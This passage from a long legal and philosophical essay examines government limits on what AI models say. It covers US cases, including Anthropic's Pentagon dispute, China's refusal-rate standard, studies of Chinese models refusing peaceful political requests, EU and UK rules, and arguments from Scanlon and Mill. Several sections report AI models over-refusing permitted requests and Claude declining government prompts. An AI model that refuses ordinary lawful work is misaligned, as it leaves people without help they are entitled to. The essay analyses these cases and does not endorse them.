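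Weiser and Governor Jared Polis had both expressed doubts about the law. By the end of April the legislature had postponed it but had not agreed on a replacement. A repeal or rewrite would probably end xAI's case without a ruling on its free-speech claims, because courts seldom decide challenges to a statute that no longer applies.

Trump had singled out the Colorado law in an executive order in December 2025, claiming that it could make models "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. That claim is plausible if a law makes a chatbot misreport a crime statistic. It fits lending badly, because a lender that stops using postcodes has changed how it makes decisions without stating anything false. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination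 Law* notes that the administration followed the order with a proposed framework for federal legislation in March 2026. Only a court or Congress, not the president, could set Colorado's law aside, and Cooper and colleagues wrote in April that attempts to pass a federal law overriding state AI rules had so far failed.

### The government as a customer

A government has more freedom when it buys a model than when it regulates one. A health agency can require a chatbot it buys to recommend vaccination, just as it can commission a leaflet that does, and nobody has a right to sell the agency a chatbot that argues against vaccination.

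Trump relied on this freedom in July 2025, when he signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the dogma that models must not favour. A law imposing the same rule on all chatbots would probably be unconstitutional, because it would define neutrality by naming one side's errors. The order is much easier to defend as a specification for the government's own tools, but it may still affect other people, because a company that does not want to maintain two versions might give everyone the model it built for the government.

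The government's freedom as a buyer has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive money to fight AIDS. Congress's power to decide what the money paid for did not let it control what the groups said for themselves. By the same reasoning, an agency could require a neutral model for its own staff but probably could not refuse to deal with a company because its public chatbot leaned left.

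Officials also may not freely use government contracts to punish critics. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment protects contractors like him, but that courts must weigh a contractor's right to speak against the government's needs as a customer. That test gives the government more leeway than the one for laws that bind everybody.

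### Threats without a law

Officials can also press a company to change its model without passing a law or signing a contract. The main case limiting this is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurance companies in New York. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that after a school shooting in 2018 she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not use threats of official action to suppress somebody's speech. Courts consider the official's words, the official's authority over the company, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the company took the words as a threat.

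Bailey's letter to OpenAI has most of these features. He could investigate companies under Missouri's consumer laws, he threatened to do so, and he was objecting to a particular political answer, a ranking of presidents on antisemitism. A senator who only complained about the same ranking on television would be within her rights. Bailey might have had a better case if OpenAI had advertised a specific, testable kind of neutrality and failed to provide it. But the ranking is an opinion, and nobody can prove it wrong the way a buyer can prove a product faulty.

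*Vullo* is hard to use in practice. An appeals court later held that Vullo herself was immune from damages because the law was not clear enough when she acted. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users blamed the removal of their posts on pressure from the Biden administration. The Supreme Court dismissed their case because they could not show that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals. A user whose chatbot began refusing to rank presidents would have the same trouble proving the cause. FIRE assumes that Bailey's letter put considerable pressure on OpenAI, but it gives no evidence that ChatGPT's answers changed. It also points out that Bailey represented Missouri in *Murthy* and argued against the kind of pressure he later applied.

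### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In its dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the government was a customer that also threatened and regulated the company. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These were contract terms rather than refusals built into the model, and Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. But Claude had refused other government requests. In 2025 it declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial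 version, until Anthropic worked with the agency on a solution.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The department then formally designated the company a risk under two statutes, so two courts heard the dispute.

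Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier but found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling", and the memorandum justifying the designation cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without criticising it publicly. Lin rejected this because the department had worked under the same restrictions for two years without raising any such risk, and the day after the designation one of its officials wrote that a deal was "very close". She held that banning contractors from unrelated dealings with the company went far beyond a customer's powers, and that the government would lose even under the more lenient test for contractors. She cited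 *Vullo* in rejecting the government's claim that a contract dispute involves no protected speech.

Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's right to argue publicly for limits on AI, but it does not establish a right to impose those limits on a customer. She did not decide the company's separate claim of viewpoint discrimination.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September in the case about the other designation, which rests on a 2018 supply chain security law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning of Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the 2–1 majority. He agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. He also read the 2018 law to cover any risk that someone might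 "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic had said it could not interfere with a model already in use, as Lin also found. Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department could not use old versions indefinitely.

The courts' findings about motive are hard to reconcile, since the same officials made both designations in the same week. The findings differ partly because the courts reviewed different actions. Katsas considered only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, for which a dispute over contract terms is a natural explanation. Lin also had to explain a ban covering agencies with no connection to defence and a boycott covering business unrelated to the government.

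Katsas's reading of the statute matters more for refusals than his finding about motive. The court counted it against Anthropic that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Nearly every company trains its models to decline some requests, so nearly every company could fit the majority's definition if its model declined a lawful military request. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that "manipulate", listed with words like "sabotage", should mean deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. However, the majority's reading applies only to government supply chains and gives no official the power to fine a company because its public chatbot will not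 answer a question.

On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the petition, because it has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, and appears not to have done so since. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision. For now, the designation that Lin set aside has no effect, while the one under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the department's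 systems.

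## How do China, the European Union and Britain restrict what models say?

China tells companies which kinds of questions a model must refuse and sets a test to check that it does. The European Union and Britain mostly require companies to guard against illegal or seriously harmful outputs, and their courts ask whether a restriction limits freedom more than its purpose justifies.

### China's refusal test

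*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the rules that took effect in China on 15 August 2023. AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it opens to the public. In 2024, 238 services registered.

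The current national standard explaining how to carry out the assessment, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but its drafters meant it to support registration, so companies have a strong reason to follow it.

The Chinese standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and "harming the national image". Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are badly wrong or useless answers from specialised services, such as medical ones. Western laws also restrict defamation and obscenity, but few democracies would let a government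 ban an accurate account of a strike because it could harm the national image.

An assessor then tests the model with three banks of questions.

| Test | Smallest bank allowed | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output contain any of the 31 risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of them |
| Does the model refuse what it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
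| Does the model answer what it should answer? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model can therefore pass even if 100 of 1,000 sampled outputs contain banned content. The drafters evidently understood that no company can reduce forbidden outputs to zero. The underlying ban still applies, so a company that passes the test could still face punishment for a particular answer.

The 5% maximum stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything that mentions China. The third bank must include questions on China's political system, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as on gender, age, occupation and health. If an assessor samples 300 of them, the model may refuse no more than 15. The standard also says that a model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or unhealthy content. Neither Adam's Law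 nor the GUARD Act sets such a limit on over-refusal.

The limit on refusals protects much less than it seems to. The standard lists the subjects that test questions must cover but not the questions themselves, so an assessor can ask how the National People's Congress works and leave out why soldiers fired on protesters in Beijing in 1989. The limit also applies only to how often a model refuses, not to whether its answers are candid. A model can pass by repeating the government's account of the Congress, but if it explains how little power the Congress has, it might fail the first test for harming the national image. Users who persist also risk losing access, because the standard calls for companies to set rules for suspending service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material.

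### Do Chinese models refuse because of the law?

Chinese models refuse more political questions than American models, but it is harder to show that the law is the reason. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, asking each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 10% for ChatGLM to 60% for BaiChuan, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model's refusal rate exceeded 2.8%. Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

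Training data could explain part of the gap. Censors have removed a great deal from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on what remains might handle these subjects badly even if its developer never considered the law. To test this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. The models refused less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. That second gap also shrank on 30 topics that people in China can discuss fairly openly. This is evidence against explanations such as weaker engineering, which should affect every topic, but it is weaker evidence against training data, because Chinese text is also thinnest on the most sensitive topics.

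The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the 2023 rules took effect and refused least of the four Chinese models, which also suggests that the rules may have increased refusals. But it is only one model, and the academic group that made it may have had different priorities. Pan and Xu say they have not shown that regulation caused the refusals.

For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented places. One of them, Kimi, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. General caution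 about politics would not explain this difference, because only the place had changed.

The four American models also refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad, which Chinese registration rules are very unlikely to explain. The models may have learned that organising a petition in China can be dangerous for the person who asks. If Chinese models learned the same thing, it could account for about 23 points of their 62-point gap. The rest might come from the law, training data or a company's own caution, and Liu and colleagues accept that they cannot separate these causes. When they repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap fell to about 20 points, partly because the models more often evaded a request without openly refusing it, in 23% of answers in Chinese compared with 2% in English.

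The kinds of requests the models refused point more clearly towards government policy. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors worry more about people organising than about complaints. The Chinese models followed this pattern, refusing 59.7% of requests for help in organising others and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 53.7% of requests to organise in *support* of the government, which a simple bias against dissent would not easily explain.

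The models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests instead of acting on them, three of the four recognised them as criticism 95% of the time. So the models could usually tell criticism from organising but often refused anyway. One explanation is that a company risks more by allowing a forbidden answer than by refusing a permitted one. The 5% limit on refusals does little to correct this, because the bank of questions that a model must answer need not contain any criticism.

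People outside China may meet these refusals too, depending on how the developer produced them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek's R1 model, recorded the service returning the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. The message appears to come from a separate filter, which people can avoid by downloading the model. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's political refusals carried over to other models that developers had trained on its outputs. A filter would not carry over this way, so a company in Berlin that builds on a Chinese model may import some of its refusals. Not every refusal is censorship, however. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some of the refusals it counted were replies that the model could not identify a politician.

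### The right to receive information in Europe

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues scored six jurisdictions on how well their laws protect free expression in generative AI. The United States scored 93.8%, the European Union 91.3%, Brazil 85.8%, South Korea 70.0%, India 58.5% and China 12.0%. The gap between the United States and the European Union is too small to mean much, since the scores depend on judgements about how to weigh very different laws. American and European courts also reason differently, despite the close scores.

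Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". The convention binds 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member. Because Article 10 protects receiving information as well as imparting it, a user whose chatbot is legally required to refuse a request has an obvious starting point for a claim, and a court need not first decide whether the model or its maker is speaking. In 1990 the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ruled for Autronic, a Swiss company that wanted to receive a Soviet television signal to demonstrate its satellite dishes. Autronic had no interest in the programmes' content, but the court held that Article 10 also protects the means of receiving information. The court does not appear to have ruled on a chatbot yet.

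Article 10 also lists reasons for restricting expression, such as national security, the prevention of crime and the protection of other people's rights. A restriction must have a basis in law, serve one of these aims and be "necessary in a democratic society". The EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression in similar terms.

European judges use a test called proportionality to decide whether a restriction is justified. They ask whether the rule helps to achieve its aim (*suitability*), whether a milder rule would achieve it just as well (*necessity*), and whether the benefit is large enough to justify the freedom that people lose (*balance*). American judges ask similar questions under strict scrutiny, but mainly about content-based laws, whereas European judges apply proportionality to restrictions of every kind and uphold many of them. The Strasbourg court also gives governments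 some room to reach different answers on contested moral questions.

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information. The word "seek", which is not in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, fits asking a chatbot a question well. The treaty allows restrictions on expression to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. The UN committee that interprets it applies much the same three-step test as European judges. China's ban on harming the national image would be hard to justify under the treaty because a country's image is not among the permitted reasons. But China, which signed the treaty in 1998, has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people could not enforce its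 main rights directly in American courts.

### The European Union's rules on outputs

Most of the EU's AI Act regulates matters other than what chatbots say, such as the systems that employers use to choose staff. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a term that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues consider poorly defined. A company unsure whether one-sided political writing counts as a systemic risk has a reason to make its model refuse to produce it.

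The EU AI Act's transparency rules require companies to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as artificial, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. These rules don't require models to refuse requests, so a satirist can still make and publish a fake video of a minister. Marking therefore burdens expression much less than a ban would.

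The Digital Services Act covers services that store or spread what users supply, so it applies poorly to a private chatbot. It applies more clearly once someone posts a picture the chatbot generated to a social network. The network must then let people report illegal content and must explain why it removes posts. The largest platforms must also assess systemic risks, including harm to free expression. That gives them some reason to avoid removing too much, although the act sets no numerical limit like China's.

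Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also directly banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

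The introductory notes to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, explain its scope. A company may not market a system that it intends for making the forbidden images. It also may not market a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions, such as data cleaning, filters and "refusal training". People who use AI systems break the rule only if they set out to make the forbidden material.

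The ban is much narrower than Minnesota's nudification law. It covers exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, so a picture of a politician in swimwear remains lawful. It exempts images that the person depicted has agreed to and images of cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. A company does not necessarily break the ban if its reasonable precautions occasionally fail.

### The nudification ban under the proportionality test

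The EU says in the notes to the regulation that the ban restricts free expression but is justified and proportionate. A court would check this for itself, but it would easily accept the ban's aim, because a fake nude violates a person's dignity and private life, which European law protects.

The ban probably passes the suitability step, though it will not stop every app. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that one in six women members appeared in deepfake pornography or had some association with it, though the association was often loose, such as an old search result for a page that may never have held an image. They found manipulated sexual images of eight women members still online, and pages connecting 22 members to AI tools for making such images. Most of the harm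 is on small sites, many outside the EU, whose owners may ignore the ban. But a rule can be suitable without fully solving the problem, and this one should at least make the well-known image generators refuse such requests.

At the necessity step, a challenger could propose punishing the people who make the images, or requiring websites to remove them quickly. Shultz and colleagues note that the United States and Britain now require removal within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. Such rules don't restrict image generators, but, as Minnesota argued about similar laws, they usually come too late to prevent the harm. Labeling the images as fake would not help much, since a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her is humiliated even if they know it is fake. None of these measures would protect victims as well as the ban.

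Satire makes the balance harder to strike. In 1998 a Vienna gallery showed a painting by Otto Mühl of public figures, including Mother Teresa and several Austrian politicians, naked and having sex. Mühl painted the bodies and used newspaper photographs for the heads. An Austrian court banned the gallery from showing it, but in 2007 the Strasbourg court ruled for the gallery by four votes to three, treating the painting as caricature. Suppose an artist now asks an image generator for something similar. The EU's notes exclude cartoonish bodies, but under them a picture may still count as realistic because of the person's face. It is unclear whether the exclusion would cover the artist's request, and a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover would probably refuse it.

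The ban as a whole would very likely survive, because it leaves satirists many other ways to mock a politician. A court could still protect a particular work like Mühl's by reading "realistic" narrowly. The campaign group European Digital Rights objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the new bans and bypassed the AI Act's procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions. A slower review might have settled whether satire needs an exemption.

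### Britain's gap for private chatbots

Britain's Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, requires the services it covers to protect all users from illegal content and to protect people under 18 from other harmful content (Woodhouse 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). It applies to services on which users share material with one another. It therefore covers a picture made by a chatbot if someone posts it on a social network, but it may not cover a conversation between one person and a chatbot.

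On 8 December 2026 the government began a seven-week consultation on closing this gap, announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the regulator, Ofcom, would be able to enforce the rules on illegal content against chatbots, image generators and coding tools. Depending on which crimes the rules covered, a coding tool might then have to refuse the network administrator's request for an exploit. Parliament has not enacted these proposals.

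Extending the existing rules to chatbots is hard because many crimes depend on intent. In Britain, encouraging another person to commit suicide or seriously injure themselves is a crime only if the encouragement is intentional. The Online Safety Act requires services to judge content from a bot by the state of mind of whoever may be assumed to control it. If a chatbot tells a despairing user to hurt himself, the company did not intend that reply and the user was not encouraging anyone else, so on a literal reading the reply might not be illegal. Parliament could solve this by listing the outputs that chatbots must avoid, but that would create new speech rules instead of enforcing existing criminal law.

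Britain has restricted fake nudes mainly by targeting users. A 2025 statute made it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. A company could challenge new rules on chatbots under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply. But those courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament; they can only declare that it conflicts with the convention and leave Parliament to decide what to do.

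### A ban on hateful output in both systems

Suppose a law forbids AI models from producing text that promotes hatred of people because of their race or religion. A man asks for a leaflet that calls a religious minority vermin and urges readers to drive them out of town. A teacher asks for an imitation of a Nazi pamphlet to analyse with her class. A campaigner asks for the best case for ending immigration from Muslim countries.

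If an American court accepted that the outputs were covered speech, it would very likely strike the law down. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the city had charged a teenager with burning a cross on a Black family's lawn, under an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger on the basis of race, religion or gender. The Supreme Court held that even among insults a city may otherwise ban, it may not single out those that express views it disfavours. The ban on hateful output has the same defect, because it would let a model write that all religions deserve respect but not that one of them deserves contempt. The state could still punish the man with the leaflet if he handed it to a mob that was about to attack, but otherwise American law mostly leaves it to his critics to respond.

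A European court would accept that protecting minorities is a legitimate aim and then weigh the requests separately. It would almost certainly uphold the refusal of the leaflet. In 2009 the Strasbourg court upheld, by four votes to three, the conviction of a Belgian party leader whose leaflets stirred up hatred of immigrants. The teacher would have a strong case. In 1994 the same court ruled for Jens Jersild, a Danish journalist convicted for broadcasting an interview with racist youths. It reasoned that he was informing the public and did not share their views. The campaigner's request is the hardest to decide, because political argument receives strong protection in Europe but the Belgian decision shows that this protection has limits. A nervous company might refuse to help him.

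A company's lack of intent behind its model's words would matter less in Europe. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights allowed Estonia to hold a news website liable for hateful and threatening comments its readers had posted. Intent matters more in international law. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires countries to prohibit advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Under UN guidance on serious cases, courts should consider the speaker's standing and intent and how many people the words reached. A model has no standing or intent of its own, and its reply initially reaches one person. The United States accepted Article 20 only as far as its own Constitution allows.

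A company's best argument in Europe is that a chatbot's reply to one user is not public until the user publishes it. EU law requires countries to criminalise *public* incitement to hatred. The company could say that punishing people who distribute hateful leaflets would work nearly as well as making every model refuse to write them, and would not affect teachers or campaigners. A government could answer that one person with a chatbot can produce thousands of leaflets in an afternoon, faster than the police can trace them. If the court sided with the company, the legislature could pass a narrower law that covered only incitement and exempted education and political argument. In the United States those changes would probably not save the law, because it would still single out hateful messages.

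## Is it wrong in itself to make a model refuse?

Better legislators and officials could reduce vague wording, mistaken refusals and political abuse. Suppose the law were clear, officials enforced it honestly, and models refused exactly what it required. Any remaining objection would be intrinsic, because it would concern the refusal itself. Anyone who raises such an objection has to say whom the law wrongs.

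The philosopher Étienne Brown imagines two laws in *Free to Speak, Not to Listen*, an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog. A safety ban forbids companies to sell chatbots that fail safety tests, for example because they give detailed instructions for building weapons, generate dangerous conspiracy theories or encourage self-harm. A bias ban forbids companies to sell chatbots unless they can show that the chatbots are politically unbiased and present a range of views on controversial issues. Neither law stops anybody from speaking, since users may still type any question they like and the laws affect only the replies.

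The safety ban covers three different kinds of output. Weapons instructions help someone do what they already want to do. A conspiracy theory may convince someone of something false, and encouragement to self-harm may push someone who cannot think clearly at the time to hurt themselves. An argument against withholding one kind may not apply to the others.

### The model

Some philosophers call AI systems agents. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown 2026) describes Christian List's view that an agent needs states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on its surroundings based on both. A chess program with a robot arm arguably qualifies, since it represents the board, aims at checkmate and moves the pieces. But List doubts that such a system has rights, because he thinks that only conscious beings have them and that current computers are not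 conscious.

John Basl and Joseph Bowen reach the same conclusion by arguing that a being can hold rights only if its life can go well or badly for it, that only conscious beings have such lives, and that AI is not conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel's work casts doubt on the last step. Theories of consciousness have conflicting implications for whether machines can be conscious, nobody knows how to settle the conflict, and Schwitzgebel expects the uncertainty to last. Some people would therefore give AI systems rights as a precaution.

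Making a conscious model refuse would wrong it only if refusing were bad for it. Training shapes whatever preferences a model has, so one that has learned to decline weapons questions may have no wish to answer them, and might equally mind being made to answer. If, to use invented figures, there were a 10% chance that a model is conscious and a 10% chance that a conscious model would mind refusing, the chance that a refusal hurts it would be 1%. That might still matter across billions of conversations, but it would matter just as much if a company chose the refusals itself. A model's welfare could therefore be a reason to train it differently, but not a particular reason to object to a legal mandate.

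Butlin and Viebahn (2025) also deny that language models can assert anything. In their view, as Brown explains it, only a speaker whom others can sanction can make an assertion. If a friend lies, people trust her less, which is bad for her and gives her a reason to stop. If a thermometer is wrong, people stop relying on it, but that isn't bad for the thermometer. A model, unlike a thermometer, may adjust to criticism, but Butlin and Viebahn think that losing credibility isn't bad for the model either. This step assumes that models have no interests, so Schwitzgebel's uncertainty affects it too.

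Butlin and Viebahn add that an AI system can make assertions on behalf of a person. In a similar case in 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal could sanction the airline even though nobody could sanction the chatbot. Even if a model has no claim of its own, the company or the user may have one.

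### The company

A company is not conscious, so any moral right it has must serve the people it affects. Its claim to free expression depends on whether its choices about the model express anything. The usual American test comes from a 1974 case about a student who hung a flag from his window with a peace symbol taped to it. Under this test, conduct is expressive if the person doing it means to convey a particular message and the audience would recognise it.

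Brown doubts that every guardrail is expressive. A chatbot that urges suicidal users to find professional help sends a message that most of them would understand, and he considers training it to do so at least as expressive as writing a platform's moderation rules. But a user whose chatbot won't continue a sexual conversation may see only a technical limit, like a spam filter. The same is true of a refusal to explain a weapon, which the user could attribute to the company's disapproval, its fear of a lawsuit or a clumsy filter. If the law requires every company to refuse, users can tell even less from a refusal about what any one company thinks.

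The safety ban, however, burdens a company that wants its model to *answer*. The company would need to show that answering conveys its message, and a model's explanation of how to culture a pathogen conveys little, if any, message from the company. Brown suggests a wider idea of expression when he discusses social media. He imagines a newspaper editor who prints whatever readers find engaging because they work hard and deserve a good time, and he thinks this policy is as expressive as a more serious editor's. If so, a cook who serves whatever sells is also expressing something, and a company could describe nearly any product decision as speech.

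Some companies have a better complaint against the bias ban. Suppose forty members of a parish pay for a chatbot that argues from Catholic teaching and sell subscriptions to cover its costs. They intend the slant and believe what the chatbot argues, and subscribers recognise the slant. Making them add the case for abortion would wrong them in much the same way as making them print it in the parish magazine. A large company whose model leans left because of its training data has a much weaker complaint, since nobody there chose the slant.

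In *A Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, the philosopher and legal scholar Seana Shiffrin (2011) gives a reason for treating these two companies differently. She argues that the speech of ordinary business corporations deserves weaker protection because it does not directly reveal what any individual thinks, and because competition puts pressure on its content. She accepts that some people in business sincerely believe what they say. The parishioners are closer to those people than to a firm that adjusts its model's opinions to keep its customers.

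### Arguments that the state fears will persuade

Users have interests, but it is harder to say whether a refusal can wrong them when they remain free to speak. In 1972 the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon published *A Theory of Freedom of Expression*, which judges a law by the reasons for it. Under its central rule, which he called the Millian Principle after John Stuart Mill, a state may not justify restricting expression by the harm of people coming to hold false beliefs, or by the harm they will do because the expression convinced them that it was worth doing. Scanlon reasoned that autonomous people decide for themselves what to believe and do, so they could not accept a state's authority to keep arguments from them because they might be persuaded.

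Suppose a man asks a chatbot for the strongest case that a vaccine secretly sterilises people. The state fears that he will believe it, or that the belief will lead him to burn down a clinic. Under the Millian Principle, neither fear can justify making the model refuse, though the state may still punish arson. This holds even though the answer has no human author, because the law wrongs the reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers would object even to a ban on watching sunsets if the state disliked the thoughts that sunsets prompt.

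The legal scholar David Strauss defended a similar rule, the persuasion principle. According to the encyclopedia, it bars a government from suppressing speech for fear that the speech will persuade people to do things officials consider harmful. In *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression*, Strauss (1991) compared breaking this rule to lying, because a government that hides an argument from people controls what they conclude by interfering with their reasoning, as a liar does. He allowed exceptions when the consequences of following the rule would be too severe.

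By persuasion Strauss meant an appeal to reason, so his principle gives lies and manipulation much less protection. The man who asked for the vaccine theory knows he is getting one side. But if a mother asks which vaccines her son needs for school and the model volunteers the same theory as fact, it has misled her. A rule against volunteering such falsehoods is therefore easier to defend than a rule against supplying the argument on request. Strauss also thought his principle did too little to address private parties who wrong people in the ways that governments do. A company that secretly slants its chatbot's answers interferes with users' reasoning too, so his concern for autonomy could support a ban on *hidden* bias.

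Encouragement to self-harm is a hard case for Scanlon's principle. Read literally, the principle would protect a chatbot that persuaded a healthy adult to kill himself, because the harm would come from his being convinced. A defender could accept this protection for a model that writes a student an essay on Seneca's view of suicide, but much less easily for one that tells a despairing man every night that nobody would miss him. The second model, though, is wearing the man down rather than giving him reasons, and Scanlon allowed exceptions where people's capacity to deliberate is badly impaired. His principle therefore gives a reason to let a model write the essay but little reason to let it pressure the man.

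### Technical means

Scanlon did not intend his principle to protect dangerous instructions. He imagined an inventor who hates humanity and discovers how anyone could make nerve gas in a kitchen. Scanlon thought the state could stop him from handing out the recipe just as it could stop him from handing out the gas. Someone persuaded to commit a crime has judged for himself that it is worth committing, whereas a recipe merely enables its user to do something he may already have wanted to do.

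Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare include the question of whether an adviser in a bank robbery bears less responsibility than the getaway driver. He may bear more if he talked the others into it, so the difference between persuading people and equipping them can't be only a matter of blame. A better explanation is the authority that the state must claim in each case. To silence someone who argues that robbing banks is justified, the state must claim a say in what other people may come to think. It doesn't need that authority to keep a safe's combination out of a chatbot's replies.

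The same text can be both an argument and a tool. The network administrator wants a working exploit because it would convince her manager that the server is in danger. In 1979, a judge stopped *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine wanted to show its readers how little official secrecy protected. In both cases, the state fears what a thief or a bomb-maker would do with the details, not that the manager or the readers will be convinced. The administrator loses useful evidence, and that loss matters, but the state has not tried to control her judgement.

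A model can separate arguments from tools more easily than a publisher can. A court that objects to four pages of a printed book may have to stop the whole edition, but a model can leave exploit code out of an essay arguing that governments should not stockpile exploits. If a law makes the model refuse to write the essay too, the danger of the code does not justify that part of the refusal.

Mill discussed a similar problem, the sale of poisons, in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought the state could ban them if people bought them only to commit murder, but people also bought them for innocent purposes. He therefore preferred to have sellers record each buyer's name and stated purpose. The equivalent for exploits would be to supply them to people who can show they work in security. A register is less adequate for nerve agents, because one buyer who lies about his purpose could kill thousands,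 and few people have an innocent use for the recipe.

### Why Scanlon changed his mind

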